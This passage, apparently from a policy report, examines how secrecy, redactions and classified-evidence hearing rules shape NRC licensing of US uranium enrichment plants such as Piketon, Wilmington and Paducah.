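Outsiders can't check how much uranium is inside the machines, how a machine fails at full speed or whether a fault could enrich uranium beyond the intended level. Sometimes the company can replace a secret with a worst-case assumption. Because real-time measurements of enrichment were not reliable enough, USEC's safety calculations assumed the highest credible enrichment for each operation, up to 10 percent. A reader can check the rest of such a calculation without knowing how the cascade controls enrichment,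 but someone with a clearance still has to confirm that the assumed maximum is correct.

The public therefore seems able to analyze most kinds of accident that could hurt neighbors. A percentage is harder to give because it would require the complete list of accidents, including those in the classified part of the plant. Outsiders also have to trust the staff's judgment that the secret process adds little to the total risk.

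### A process without operating experience

At Wilmington, the Licensing Board asked the staff how it had tested GLE's safety case for a laser process with no full-scale operating record. The NRC answered that it had applied the same principles it uses for other enrichment plants. A laser plant still has to contain uranium hexafluoride and prevent chain reactions, and the standards for pressure vessels apply regardless of the process inside them.

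The staff examined some accidents in more depth than others. It first checked GLE's methods across the plant, then chose some processes for a "vertical slice" review, in which it followed particular accidents from the first failure to the final consequence. One of these reviews covered the section that housed the laser separation process, where the staff's main concern was that the process might enrich uranium too far. Reviewers used hazard studies, criticality calculations and risk analyses to check the company's assumptions, its models and the estimated reliability of its safeguards.

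The Board also asked how the staff knew that GLE had found all the significant accidents and had not underestimated their likelihood. The staff replied that the failure rates came from guidance that engineers generally regard as cautious, and they judged that this caution made up for the lack of experience. Cautious failure rates address likelihood, but they do not protect against an accident that nobody has listed. To judge whether the list was complete, the staff relied on GLE's structured "what if" study, their own sampling and the similarity of most hazards to familiar ones. They also pointed out that GLE would have to record failures of its safeguards, so operating experience would expose bad estimates. GLE never built the plant, so there was no such experience.

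The NRC staff did not review GLE's program for protecting workers from the plant's lasers, because North Carolina's labor department had jurisdiction over it. The NRC also did not require the plant's industrial safety manager to have any training in laser safety. The division of legal powers caused this gap, but secrecy could make it worse, since a state inspector would presumably need a clearance to see the classified equipment.

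Reviewers also checked that GLE had committed to recognized methods for criticality calculations. They did not necessarily examine the specific calculations for the areas where workers would handle and store enriched uranium, and left those to later inspections. This is a sensible use of limited time if the inspectors follow up, but a favorable safety report does not show that the staff has verified every number it relies on.

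There is some evidence that the review improved the plant. While examining earthquakes, the staff found that its interim guidance was inconsistent with the "highly unlikely" standard at the Wilmington site, and GLE changed its approach as a result. The review also contained mistakes. After a question from the Board, the staff admitted that its section on soil settlement had ended by approving GLE's analysis of earthquakes instead of its analysis of settlement and the soil's capacity to bear weight. The error was harmless, and people outside the review team could read the passage that contained it. Far fewer people would be able to notice a similar error in a classified chapter.

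### Licensing an unfinished design

Neither USEC nor GLE had finished designing its plant when the staff approved it. Companies have good reason to apply early, because detailed design is expensive and lenders may want to see a license first. But the NRC then has to judge a plant that may change before anyone builds it. This became its own hearing topic at Wilmington, and GE-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment's *Prefiled Testimony and Exhibits on Topics 2B, 4, and 6* (2012) included testimony under the heading "Licensing An Evolving Design".

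During the staff's visit, GLE mentioned possible future changes but said that the design was fixed for the purposes of licensing. The staff reviewed this baseline design and the engineering codes that GLE promised to follow when it completed the details. The staff then relied on rules about changes to keep the final plant within what they had approved.

GLE asked for permission to enrich to 8 percent but submitted design information only for 5 percent, and the NRC did not review a plant designed for the higher level. The license allowed 8 percent with a condition. Before withdrawing any product above 5 percent, GLE would have had to demonstrate at least 60 days in advance that it met the criticality requirements, and then wait for the NRC's approval.

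For other changes, 10 CFR 70.72 separates those that need approval from those that a company can make itself. The company needs a license amendment if, for example, a change:

- creates a new type of accident that would exceed the limits in § 70.61 without safeguards;
- uses a new process, technology or control system with which the company has no experience;
- removes a necessary safeguard without an equivalent replacement; or
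- alters the only safeguard against an accident that would exceed the limits.

The company first decides whether a change needs NRC approval. GLE also obtained permission to revise the license application itself without approval, as long as the revision did not weaken a safety commitment. It had to document such changes and report them within three months, and NRC inspectors would check a sample. Without this permission, even a harmless management reorganization could have required a license amendment. The weakness is that the company may wrongly judge that a change doesn't reduce safety, and the NRC may learn of the error only after the company has made the change.

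USEC made commitments to cover the unfinished parts of its design. Echols and colleagues listed those that the staff considered important to safety in more than 20 pages of testimony, not counting those in two restricted appendices. They range from general statements that USEC would operate safely to precise limits on corrosion. USEC promised to check the final design against the safety analysis, so that the analysis would still cover every credible accident. It also stated that none of its items relied on for safety used software or digital devices, and a license condition required it to get the NRC's approval of the applicable standards before that changed. The staff had not asked for a detailed schedule for meeting the commitments, but USEC had to meet them before the plant could operate.

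The last check is an inspection before the plant opens. A license allows a company to start building, but under section 193(c) of the Atomic Energy Act it may not begin operating until the NRC has verified that the plant matches the license. At Wilmington, the NRC intended to apply this requirement to each construction phase and each group of enrichment equipment. NRC headquarters would rank the plant's safeguards by risk, and inspectors would use the ranking to choose which ones to examine. The procedure suits a factory because a factory cannot handle uranium until it is built. It also gives the NRC a second chance to find what the licensing review missed, since inspectors can examine the machines themselves instead of relying on drawings.

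### Hours and months

In 2020 the NRC estimated that reviewing a license amendment for Centrus, USEC's successor, would take 2,650 staff hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work, and cost about $737,000. Centrus wanted to use 16 centrifuges at Piketon to make high-assay fuel, which some advanced reactors need. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for the High Assay Low Enriched Uranium Demonstration Program* (2021) gives the enrichment limit as 19.75 percent, almost twice the level in the original license. The staff concentrated on what had changed since 2006 but also rechecked older commitments where the rules or guidance were new.

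The NRC expects to spend 8,750 hours on Orano's commercial plant, only 3.3 times as many as on the group of 16 machines, although the plant would be vastly larger. The work evidently depends more on the number of subjects reviewers have to cover than on the number of machines. Both figures are advance estimates, and neither includes a breakdown of the time spent on classified material.

The months from filing to decision are easier to compare, although they include waiting time as well as work.

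| Review | Months from filing to staff safety report | Months from filing to license or amendment |
|---|---|---|
| National Enrichment Facility, New Mexico | 18 | 30 |
| American Centrifuge Plant, Ohio | 25 | 32 |
| GLE Wilmington, North Carolina | 32 | 39 |
| Centrus high-assay amendment, Ohio | 18 | 18 |
| GLE Paducah, Kentucky | At most 17 | 17 |

Centrus submitted its documents between December 2019 and June 2020, so the review took only 12 months if counted from the last submission. The NRC counts its 16 months for Paducah from when it accepted the application rather than when GLE filed it.

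NRC staff have completed fairly quick reviews before. The *Safety Evaluation Report for the National Enrichment Facility in Lea County* (2005) appeared 18 months after the company applied, but the license took another year. At the American Centrifuge Plant and Wilmington, seven months passed between the staff's report and the license. At Paducah, the whole process took less time than the staff review alone had taken for the National Enrichment Facility. Some of the time saved at Paducah was therefore probably because the Commission did not hold a separate uncontested hearing, rather than because the technical work was faster.

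Other causes are specific to GLE: the staff's earlier work on the Wilmington plant, the early environmental report and the late security plans. Political pressure may also have contributed, because Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions.

These causes affect safety differently. Familiarity with the process saves time without reducing scrutiny if reviewers look for differences between the old plant and the new one. Running tasks in parallel can also be harmless. Late documents are more worrying, as is a limit of one formal round of questions on each technical subject, which the NRC's original schedule for Orano set. If an answer is incomplete under such a schedule, the reviewer has to ask for an exception, accept a promise or add a license condition.

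The extension of Orano's review to June 2027 suggests that the NRC will still take more time when it needs to. But this is one case, and the applicant wanted the delay. A company eager to start building would put more pressure on the staff.

No published comparison shows whether the Paducah review was less thorough than the one at Wilmington. Their lengths aren't enough to tell, because a shorter review may contain the same amount of work. Better measures would be the hours spent in each discipline, how many accident sequences the staff followed in depth, and how often the staff's questions led GLE to change the design. The NRC could publish all three without revealing anything about the lasers.

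## What the public record shows and what it withholds

When a company files an application, it tells the NRC which parts it wants kept from the public. The NRC staff similarly withholds parts of its own findings when it publishes them. Much of the withheld material is not classified. A routine request from the American Centrifuge Plant in Ohio is a useful example because the company listed every part of the filing, including those the public cannot read.

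### One filing in eight parts

On November 30, 2022, Centrus's subsidiary, American Centrifuge Operating, asked the NRC to amend its license so that it could finish and run its 16 centrifuges under a new DOE contract. The request had eight enclosures and did not change the machines or the amount of uranium the company could hold (American Centrifuge Operating, 2022).

| Enclosure | Contents | Status | Ground for withholding |
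|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Description and justification of the changes | Public | None |
| 2 | Part of the company's security assessment | Withheld | Security-related: 10 CFR 2.390(d)(1) |
| 3 | Changes to the license application and environmental report | Public | None |
| 4 | Changes to the plan for controlling and accounting for nuclear material | Withheld | Security-related: § 2.390(d)(1); proprietary: §§ 2.390(a)(4) and 9.17(a)(4); export-controlled: 10 CFR Part 810 |
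| 5 | Changes to the security plan for classified matter | Withheld | Security-related: § 2.390(d)(1); export-controlled: Part 810 |
| 6 | Changes to the summary of the integrated safety analysis | Withheld | Security-related: § 2.390(d)(1); export-controlled: Part 810 |
| 7 | Changes to the NRC license | Public, except for the limits on how much uranium the company may hold | Security-related: § 2.390 |
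| 8 | Affidavit supporting the request to withhold | Public | None |

None of the eight enclosures is classified, not even the changes to the plan for protecting classified matter. The company marked the package as controlled unclassified information, the government's general label for unclassified material that needs protection, and barred its release to foreign nationals. These restrictions no longer apply to the rest of the package once the four withheld enclosures are separated from it. A company reviewer, identified only by a number, certified that each public enclosure contained no export-controlled information. The company sent its changes to the physical security plan, which contains Safeguards Information, in a separate letter.

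The public enclosures are fairly informative. They include the contract's target costs to the dollar and the production goals of 20 kilograms of high-assay uranium at first, then at least 900 kilograms a year. A reader can follow the company's main argument, that a new contract for the same machines creates no new kind of accident. The company also publicly concludes that security will not weaken, but the section that should explain why only refers the reader to Enclosure 2.

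Companies differ in which parts of their filings they make public. In 2024 Urenco asked to raise the enrichment limit for recycling and support systems at its New Mexico plant from 5.5 percent to just under 10 percent. It withheld its description of the changes, according to the NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (2025), but published the marked-up pages of its safety analysis report. American Centrifuge Operating had published the kind of description that Urenco withheld.

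Both companies withheld the summary of the integrated safety analysis, the document most useful to people near a plant who are worried about accidents. The summary is also missing from the public files listed on the NRC's *USEC Inc. Gas Centrifuge Deployment License Application Documents*, the agency's page for the original 2004 application.

### The legal grounds

Under 10 CFR 2.390, licensing documents are public unless an exception applies. One exception covers trade secrets and confidential business information. To claim it, a company must mark the material and submit an affidavit. The NRC then considers whether the company has kept the information confidential, whether it is available elsewhere and whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Even if the claim is sound, the NRC must weigh that harm against the public's right to know the basis for its decision.

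In the affidavit for the 2022 filing, Larry Cutlip, a senior vice president, claimed trade secrets only in Enclosure 4. He wrote that the information had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars to develop, which is very little in an industry whose plants cost billions. He also argued that any one component might be "the key to the entire puzzle", which could justify withholding almost anything. He listed prices and contract terms among the information the company normally keeps confidential, although the company had published many of those in Enclosure 1. The affidavit is therefore better evidence of the company's general policy than of what a competitor could learn from Enclosure 4.

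The security exception, section 2.390(d)(1), covers correspondence about physical protection, the protection of classified matter, and material control and accounting. It treats this correspondence as commercial information even if it has no commercial value, which lets the NRC withhold it under the business exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The safety analysis summary fits that wording less well, because it mainly concerns accidents. It is probably withheld because a list of the plant's worst accidents and the safeguards that prevent them could also help a saboteur.

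DOE, rather than the NRC, handles export control through 10 CFR Part 810, which restricts the transfer of unclassified nuclear technology to other countries and to foreign nationals.

### Why the ground matters for access and later release

An opponent of a plant may only have to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read a trade secret. The NRC lists such an agreement in the Urenco notice as a possible condition of access. For export-controlled documents, access also depends on nationality. A retired Dutch centrifuge engineer might be an ideal independent expert on the Ohio plant, but would probably need DOE's authorization to read Enclosure 6, which an American engineer would not. Neither engineer would need the clearance and cleared room that classified documents require. A group that assumed everything withheld was classified might give up on documents it could have obtained.

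The ground for withholding information also affects how long it stays withheld. A trade secret loses value as technology changes, and its owner can publish it at any time. Details of a fence or an alarm matter less once the company replaces that equipment. Export control lasts as long as DOE restricts the technology, while Restricted Data stays secret until the government declassifies it.

Even business information can be hard to obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that an agency can withhold confidential business information without showing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. Under its own rule, the NRC still considers that harm, which gives it more room to reject a weak claim. But the grounds for withholding a document often overlap. If the company dropped its trade secret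 claim for Enclosure 4, the NRC could still withhold the document on the two other grounds.

### Two ways to remove text from a staff report

In its 2006 safety evaluation report for the American Centrifuge Plant, the NRC published 12 chapters and replaced all 10 appendices with short summaries. Seven contained information that USEC had marked as export-controlled. One was both proprietary and export-controlled, and the other two, on physical security at the plant and in transport, were proprietary. Readers can see which subjects are missing and the NRC's reason for withholding each appendix.

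The summaries reveal little. Staff analyzed five possible accidents with hand calculations and computer simulations, but the public summary does not describe the accidents or give the results. It says only that the most serious consequences involved releases of uranium hexafluoride and accidental chain reactions. Six of the ten summaries end with nearly the same statement, that the risk is acceptably low. The summary of the electrical systems appendix describes the accidents covered there as related to fire and explosion, apparently because someone copied the sentence from the fire safety summary. A reader cannot tell whether the withheld appendix has the same mistake.

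The staff took a different approach in 2024, when American Centrifuge Operating wanted to hold more high-assay uranium without preparing an emergency plan. NRC rules allow this if an accident would not give anyone offsite a radiation dose of more than 1 rem or cause them to take in more than 2 milligrams of soluble uranium. In the public version of the NRC's *Safety and Security Evaluation Report*, the staff cut text in about 40 places and marked each cut with the word "redacted" in brackets.

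This approach removes most of the numbers but leaves the structure of the argument. A reader can see that the staff considered fires, explosions, leaks, external events, natural disasters and chain reactions. The staff checked the company's worst release of uranium hexafluoride with RASCAL, an NRC computer program for estimating doses after an accident. The staff's estimate of how much uranium a person offsite would take in was twice the company's. Both figures are missing, but since the staff's was below 2 milligrams, the company's must have been below 1.

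Readers can also work backwards from the limit. With the still-night dilution factor and breathing rate from the earlier example of a uranium hexafluoride release, the calculation is:

2 mg ÷ (0.0007 × 0.00035) ≈ 8,200,000 mg, or about 8 kg

If the staff assumed similar weather and distance, they must have concluded that less than 8 kilograms of uranium would escape. But an outsider cannot check that conclusion or find out why the two estimates differed. A twofold difference matters far more if the result is nine tenths of the limit than if it is a tenth. The staff wrote that their estimate "fell well below" the limit, but the public cannot verify this.

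| Staff finding | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2006: fire risk is acceptable | The fire codes and the company's general commitments | The accidents studied and the list of safeguards |
| 2006: accident risk is acceptable | The legal limits and the method of analysis | The five accidents and their calculated effects |
| 2006: money for closing the plant is adequate | The discussion of costs and the proposed funding | Relatively little |
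| 2024: the company needs no emergency plan | The limits, the types of accident and the staff's software | The amount released, the weather assumed and the doses |
| 2024: the plant needs vehicle barriers | The threat and the new license condition | The detailed reasoning and the barrier's design |

The vehicle barriers are a good example of how much the NRC can disclose about a security weakness. The staff published its concern that someone might use a vehicle to steal a large quantity of uranium. It also published a condition that barred the company from holding more uranium than its old limit until the NRC had checked the new barriers.

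Each bracketed cut could stand for a single number or several paragraphs, and only the heading on every page, "security-related information", gives a reason. When an agency releases a redacted record under the Freedom of Information Act, it must normally show how much it removed and which exemption it used, at the place of each cut if that is technically feasible. That requirement may not apply to a report the NRC publishes on its own initiative, but it would be a sensible standard for the NRC to follow.

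Some of the redactions also protect very little. The staff removed the old and new production limits from the first paragraph, but on the next page it left in a figure of about 1,400 kilograms for the production that the company's revised analysis supported. From that figure and the contract's minimum of 900 kilograms a year, which was already public, an outsider can make a reasonable guess at the scale of the missing limits.

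A few months later, the staff reviewed an extension of the same program and made only two redactions, both of production quantities. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* for that extension includes the complete financial reasoning. In several places, the staff also cites the public and non-public versions of a document side by side, so readers know that a fuller version exists and have a document number to ask for.

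None of these three reports mentions having a classified annex, and it is unconfirmed whether the NRC has written one for another enrichment plant. In the 2006 report, the staff put its most sensitive analysis in the ten appendices and did not describe any of them as classified. The staff's written reasoning therefore seems to have been unclassified, even though some of the evidence behind it was classified. If that is the usual practice, an expert without a clearance could in principle read nearly all of the staff's argument after signing the required agreements, but could not check the classified documents that support parts of it.

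### The readiness report the NRC withheld in full

Before the Ohio plant could operate, the NRC had to confirm that the company had built it as the license required. Inspectors finished a readiness inspection on August 16, 2023. On September 7 the NRC told the company that it had found "no violations of more than minor significance" but that it would not release the inspection report because it contained security-related information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC finds no serious issues with Centrus low-enriched uranium operation* (2023).

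The public therefore knows that the result was favorable but has almost no account of how the inspectors reached it. It cannot see which safeguards they tested or what minor violations, if any, they found. On June 12, two months before the inspection ended, the NRC authorized the company to put uranium hexafluoride into the machines, according to *Supplemental Proposed Changes for American Centrifuge Operating, LLC's License Application* (Fitch, 2025). The most likely explanation is that the NRC checked the plant in stages, but a reader would need the inspection report to confirm it.

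Withholding the whole report is hard to justify, because the NRC published a redacted report on theft and accidents at the same plant a year later. The agency may have thought too little would remain after redaction. The public would have learned more from even a list of the subjects inspected and the number of minor violations than it did from the letter.

### An environmental statement for a secret process

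The NRC can publish an environmental impact statement for a secret process because most of the statement concerns what enters and leaves the plant. To judge the effects on a stream, for example, reviewers need to know how much land the company will clear and what it will discharge, but not how the lasers separate uranium.

The public record includes the Ohio plant's emissions, which outsiders could check without learning anything about the centrifuges. In 2021 the NRC reported a calculated average of 0.00227 micrograms of hydrogen fluoride per cubic meter of air for the most exposed member of the public. In the first half of 2024, the average was 0.00000024 micrograms, or about 9,500 times lower, according to Fitch. The radiation dose from the plant's gases over the same six months was 0.000016 millirem, while Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. These are the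 company's own figures, but a state agency or a university could take air samples near the plant.

GLE's environmental report for Paducah was also public early in the review. The NRC's online library lists June 24, 2025 as the release date for an appendix to Global Laser Enrichment's *Environmental Report for the Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility* (2025). The NRC (2026) opened its draft impact statement to public comment from March 27 to May 11, 2026. In the *GLE Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility, McCracken County, Kentucky Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (NRC, 2026), the staff based its preliminary recommendation on GLE's report and answers to questions, early public comments, discussions with other agencies and tribal officials, and its own environmental review.

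The final statement runs to more than 200 pages. It rates the possible effects on surface water, ecology, transportation and the local economy and community as small to moderate, the project's highest ratings, according to WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment's Paducah site* (2026). Construction would disturb just under half an acre of wetland, and the NRC considered harm to species such as the Indiana bat unlikely. A local biologist could challenge any of these findings without a security clearance.

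Accidents are harder to treat this way because their effects depend on how much material could escape and which safeguards might fail, and the NRC withheld those details in its safety reports for the Ohio plant. The environmental statement is therefore more useful for judging construction and routine operation than for judging unlikely accidents, which may worry neighbors most.

### Complaints about transparency at Paducah

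The harshest public criticism of the withheld material came from an opinion article, CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), which described GLE's license application as "274 pages of black bars". That page count gives little indication of how much useful information is missing, because the description does not separate classified passages from trade secrets or security details. The description also leaves out the long environmental documents that the public could read. Still, a resident who opened the application to learn how the plant would work could reasonably have formed the same impression.

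Local residents had broader complaints. At a state Public Service Commission meeting on April 1, several speakers criticized local and federal officials for a lack of transparency. Mark Donham, who had chaired DOE's citizens' advisory board for the old Paducah plant for six years, thought the public information campaign had been poor. He said he had heard that the site would get a power plant, a data center or an enrichment plant, according to WKMS's *PSC meeting on nuclear power draws critical crowd in Paducah* (2026).

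In May a resident, Erica Moore, started a petition to halt both the GLE and General Matter projects until an independent study of their combined environmental effects was complete. The draft impact statement covered only GLE's project, according to WKMS's *New McCracken County group calling for transparency on local nuclear developments* (2026). Moore also wanted details of the incentives McCracken County had given GLE, but a county official said a nondisclosure agreement covered them.

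Most of these complaints have little to do with the secrecy of the laser process. The county could disclose its incentives without revealing anything about the technology, and the NRC could study the two plants' combined effects on traffic and water using mostly public information. Better communication might also have helped prevent basic factual errors. In its report on the final impact statement, WKMS described GLE's raw material as spent nuclear fuel, although it is depleted uranium.

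We found no published NRC reply to the complaints about transparency. Residents made many of them to county and state bodies, which may explain why we found none. The NRC normally answers comments on a draft impact statement in the final version, so it may have replied there if someone raised the issue during the comment period. When the NRC issued GLE's license in November, WKMS reported that the public was still concerned about transparency. It also reported that a lawsuit by the Kentucky Resources Council and several residents, mainly over the environmental review, had been dismissed.

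The NRC could answer the complaint about redactions by publishing an index of the withheld passages in GLE's application, with the subject, legal ground and approximate length of each. Federal agencies often give courts a similar list when someone sues for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The index would have to describe some subjects in general terms, because even a heading can reveal a secret. But residents could see how much of the missing text concerned the lasers, how much the company had withheld for commercial reasons, and which passages they could ask to read without a security clearance.

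## The licensing hearing when evidence is classified

NRC hearings are normally public. Section 181 of the Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for classified evidence, but it requires the NRC to protect that evidence while limiting the parties' ordinary rights as little as possible. The NRC's rules for this are in 10 CFR Part 2, Subpart I, which a Licensing Board applies alongside its usual procedure when a case involves Restricted Data or National Security Information.

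An enrichment case can involve two kinds of hearing, contested and mandatory. In a contested hearing, an admitted opponent (an "intervenor") argues specific objections ("contentions"). The Act requires a mandatory hearing for every enrichment plant. If there is no opponent, the judges themselves question the staff and the company. Subpart I applies to both kinds of hearing.

### From the first notice to the final record

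Under § 2.906, every party must keep classified information out of the case where practicable, even if everyone involved has a clearance. If the NRC staff expects at the outset that it cannot avoid using such information, § 2.907 requires it to file a notice of intent. A company or an intervenor that reaches the same conclusion later must also give notice. The notice is unclassified and, as far as secrecy allows, includes the subject of the evidence, its highest classification level, the stage at which the party will need it and its relevance to the case.

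For an enrichment plant, this step is close to a formality. The NRC covered it in one paragraph of its order for Orano's plant. Parts of the application are classified and the whole application may enter the record, so the staff could not avoid introducing classified information. A potential opponent could learn from the paragraph that there would be classified evidence, but not its subjects or classification level.

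A party that wants to see classified material then applies for an order under § 2.905. The application describes the subjects and classification level of the material as fully as the party can, and names the people who would read it. The Board normally decides, but the Commission decides if the material came from another agency. If the Board grants access and the NRC staff appeals, the appeal automatically suspends the order. An opponent can also appeal a refusal, but the case continues in the meantime. The difference is reasonable because nobody can reverse a disclosure, but it means delay usually hurts the opponent.

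Section 2.909 lets the Board give people time to obtain clearances by changing the order of the hearing, for example by taking evidence on floods and traffic first, or by suspending the case. A suspension can last no more than 100 days unless all the parties agree or the Board finds that a longer one would not be contrary to the public interest. A Q clearance would probably take longer than 100 days, so changing the order of the hearing is likely to help more.

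Whoever introduces classified evidence must also give the Board and every party as accurate and complete an unclassified statement of its contents as possible (§ 2.910). The Board hears the parties' suggestions for improving the statement and decides whether it can replace the classified document. If so, the document stays out of the record.

Suppose an opponent argues that a centrifuge breaking at full speed could wreck the machines around it and release gas from all of them. The company's answer depends on the speed and mass of the rotor, which are classified. In its unclassified statement, the company might write that the casing can absorb twice the energy of a broken rotor. If the opponent accepts that figure and disputes only what would happen to the pipes outside, the Board can use the statement. But if the opponent's expert doubts the figure, the Board needs the calculation behind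 it, and the expert needs a clearance to see it.

The Board may admit classified evidence only if its relevance and reliability are clear and excluding it would harm a party or the public interest (§ 2.911). Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may attend while the Board hears this evidence, and the NRC keeps the transcript apart from the public one. After hearing all the evidence, the Board reviews the record and removes any classified material the record does not need (§ 2.913).

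The most troubling provision is § 2.912, which lets the Board rely on classified evidence that an uncleared party had no chance to see. The judges must take into account that the party could not rebut it, but the rule does not specify how much less the evidence should count. A Board could ask the company the questions an opponent would have asked, but the judges would have to think of those questions themselves, and the opponent could not know whether they had.

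Under Section 2.904, if the Board or a party requests it, the Commission appoints a representative to advise on what is classified and how to protect it. The representative cannot reopen a classification decision but can tell the judges how much they may discuss in public.

Subpart I covers only classified information. Boards protect trade secrets, Safeguards Information and other sensitive unclassified material with protective orders, which set out who may read a document, where they must keep it and how they may use it. It is unconfirmed whether the hearing procedures the NRC adopted in late 2026 change Subpart I.

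### What the judges decide

In a contested hearing, the Board hears evidence from both sides and makes its own findings of fact on the admitted contentions. On every other safety question, it decides only whether the NRC staff did its job properly.

According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Issuance of Redacted Initial Decision)* (2007), the judges reviewing USEC's American Centrifuge Plant had to follow a standard the Commission set in 2005, in a case about a proposed reactor site at Clinton, Illinois. The standard called for a "simple 'sufficiency' review" of uncontested issues, in which the judges ask whether the record contains enough information to support a license and whether the staff's findings have reasonable support in logic and fact. In 2006 the Commission added that Boards should concentrate on the parts of the staff's documents where the staff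 did not adequately explain its reasoning.

On environmental questions, by contrast, the Board must decide for itself whether the environmental review complied with the main requirements of the National Environmental Policy Act and weigh the plant's benefits against its costs. The Board could therefore refuse a license on environmental grounds even if it found the staff's work adequate.

The judges have good reasons not to repeat the safety review. Three judges could not redo in a few weeks what took the staff's specialists two years, and if they disagreed with the specialists on a technical point, the judges would often be wrong. The weakness of the standard is that nobody argues the other side. On the classified parts of an application, the judges may be the only people outside the staff and the company who read the evidence before the license is issued, so it matters how much time they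 have.

The judges had little time in USEC's case. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board had planned to send the parties written questions, study the answers and hold a hearing only on what remained unresolved. On February 1, 2007, the Commission ordered it to move faster. Five days later, the Board issued nine safety topics and more than 40 questions. It added four topics on March 2 and held the hearing from March 13 to 21. The judges later acknowledged that some of their questions had "lacked optimum focus" because of the shorter schedule.

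The 13 safety topics included accident analysis, the enrichment process, license conditions and the money for closing the plant. The Board adopted the staff's proposed findings, with corrections from USEC that the staff accepted, and authorized the license on April 13. This outcome could have come from a careful review of sound work or from a hurried review, and a reader would need the transcripts to tell which. The later GLE Wilmington case is better evidence that the judges' questions have some value, because one question exposed the staff's mistaken conclusion about soil settlement.

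Two opponents tried to take part in the USEC case: the Portsmouth/Piketon Residents for Environmental Safety and Security and, filing separately, Geoffrey Sea. The Board ruled in 2005 that neither had raised an admissible contention, and the Commission upheld those rulings in April 2006. The judges still held a hearing of more than a week on the plant in 2007, because the law required one even if nobody objected.

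### Closed sessions in four cases

The National Enrichment Facility in New Mexico had the most active opponents of any enrichment plant that received a license. Two national groups, Public Citizen and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, intervened, as did two New Mexico state agencies. In 2004 the parties argued over the terms of a protective order. Such terms can matter a great deal to national groups, because an expert who reads one company's documents under a protective order normally cannot use them in a campaign against another plant.

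In 2005 the Board held some sessions in public and closed others. Much of the dispute concerned the cost of processing and disposing of depleted uranium, so the closed sessions probably protected commercial information, such as cost estimates, rather than centrifuge designs, although this is unconfirmed. Splitting the hearing let the public follow at least part of the argument.

In the USEC case, the judges also had to decide how much of their ruling the public could read. They first gave the decision only to the parties, marked for official use only and off limits to foreign nationals. USEC and the NRC staff then proposed a limited number of cuts because the decision might contain export-controlled, proprietary or other privileged information. After a conference with both parties, the judges accepted some of the cuts and rejected others. They published the decision on April 24 with rows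 of the letter x in place of the cut text.

The public therefore had to wait 11 days to learn why the Board had authorized the license. The delay was short, and the rejected cuts are evidence that the judges did more than approve what the parties proposed. They could reject cuts because the disputed text was unclassified. If it had been Restricted Data, classification officials would have made the decision. No intervenor was there to argue for publishing more.

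The Board had already decided to withhold some transcripts and exhibits, and it made clear that citing one in its public 2007 decision did not make that document public. Readers could see that the judges had relied on a particular page of withheld testimony, but they could not read it.

At Wilmington, the Board closed the entire hearing to the public on July 11 and 12, 2012. Tom Clements, an anti-nuclear campaigner from South Carolina, objected. The Board also issued its decision later than planned because it had to safeguard nonpublic material. "Nonpublic material" could mean classified information, trade secrets or both, and it is unconfirmed which of them required the Board to close both days in full.

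Clements had a reasonable case, because the NRC published the staff's written answers on subjects such as storms, earthquakes and soil, and the judges could have asked about at least those subjects in public. Full closure has practical advantages. Judges can move from questions about the weather to questions about the laser hall without stopping to clear the room, and a witness is less likely to reveal a secret by accident. But those advantages would apply to almost any hearing on an enrichment plant, and the Board in the New Mexico case managed without them.

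In a fourth case, about a different kind of plant, opponents took part in a closed hearing. DOE was building a plant at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Local and national groups argued that the company's system for tracking the plutonium could not detect a theft quickly enough. Their lawyer, Diane Curran, and their expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, presented this argument against the company and the NRC staff at the hearing in 2012. The Board ruled for the company in 2014, and DOE later abandoned the plant unfinished.

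The groups lost, but they made the company defend its system against a specialist who had read the withheld documents. Those documents appear to have been sensitive but unclassified, so the case does not show that opponents could do the same with a classified rotor design.

| Case | Kind of hearing | What the Board closed or withheld | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Enrichment Facility, 2005 | Contested | Some sessions | Probably commercial information |
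| American Centrifuge Plant, 2007 | Mandatory | Some transcripts and exhibits, and parts of the decision | Export-controlled, proprietary or other privileged information |
| GLE Wilmington, 2012 | Mandatory | Both days of the hearing | "Nonpublic material"; exact kind unconfirmed |
| Savannah River fuel plant, 2012 | Contested | The hearing | Apparently sensitive unclassified information |

It is not clear that an opponent argued about classified evidence before a Board in any of these cases. The NRC has shown that it can run closed hearings, and that a lawyer and an expert can represent a group in one. The parts of Subpart I on an opponent's access to classified information remain largely untested in enrichment cases.

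### Two hearing orders in 2026

The NRC's order of March 4, 2026, for GLE's Paducah plant largely followed the older practice. A Board would hold a mandatory hearing after the staff finished its safety report and environmental impact statement, and anyone could separately request a contested hearing.

The mandatory hearing would be in writing unless a party asked for an oral session. Within seven days of finishing both documents, the staff had to file testimony on anything unusual about the plant or the review. States, local governments and tribes then had two weeks to file statements, which the judges could use to prepare questions. If there was no contested hearing, the Board had three months from the staff's testimony to decide.

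The NRC's order of August 7 for Orano's plant changed much of this.

| | GLE Paducah, order of March 4 | Orano, order of August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for a contested hearing | Subpart G, the more formal rules | Subpart L, the simplified rules |
| Deadline for ruling on contentions | Day 150 after the notice | Day 140 after the notice |
| Start of the hearing on contested issues | Normally after the staff's final documents | Promptly, without waiting for them |
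| Deadline for the Board's decision | 28½ months after the NRC accepts the application | Day 315 after the notice |
| Mandatory hearing if a contested one takes place | Yes | No |
| Hearing if there is no contested one | Mandatory hearing before a Board | Uncontested hearing, procedures to be announced |

NRC regulations assign enrichment cases to Subpart G, but the Commission ordered the Board in Orano's case to use Subpart L for efficiency. Under Subpart G, parties can question each other's witnesses under oath before the hearing and cross-examine them during it. Under Subpart L, they mainly exchange documents, and the judges ask most of the questions. An opponent can request cross-examination but has to persuade the Board that it is necessary.

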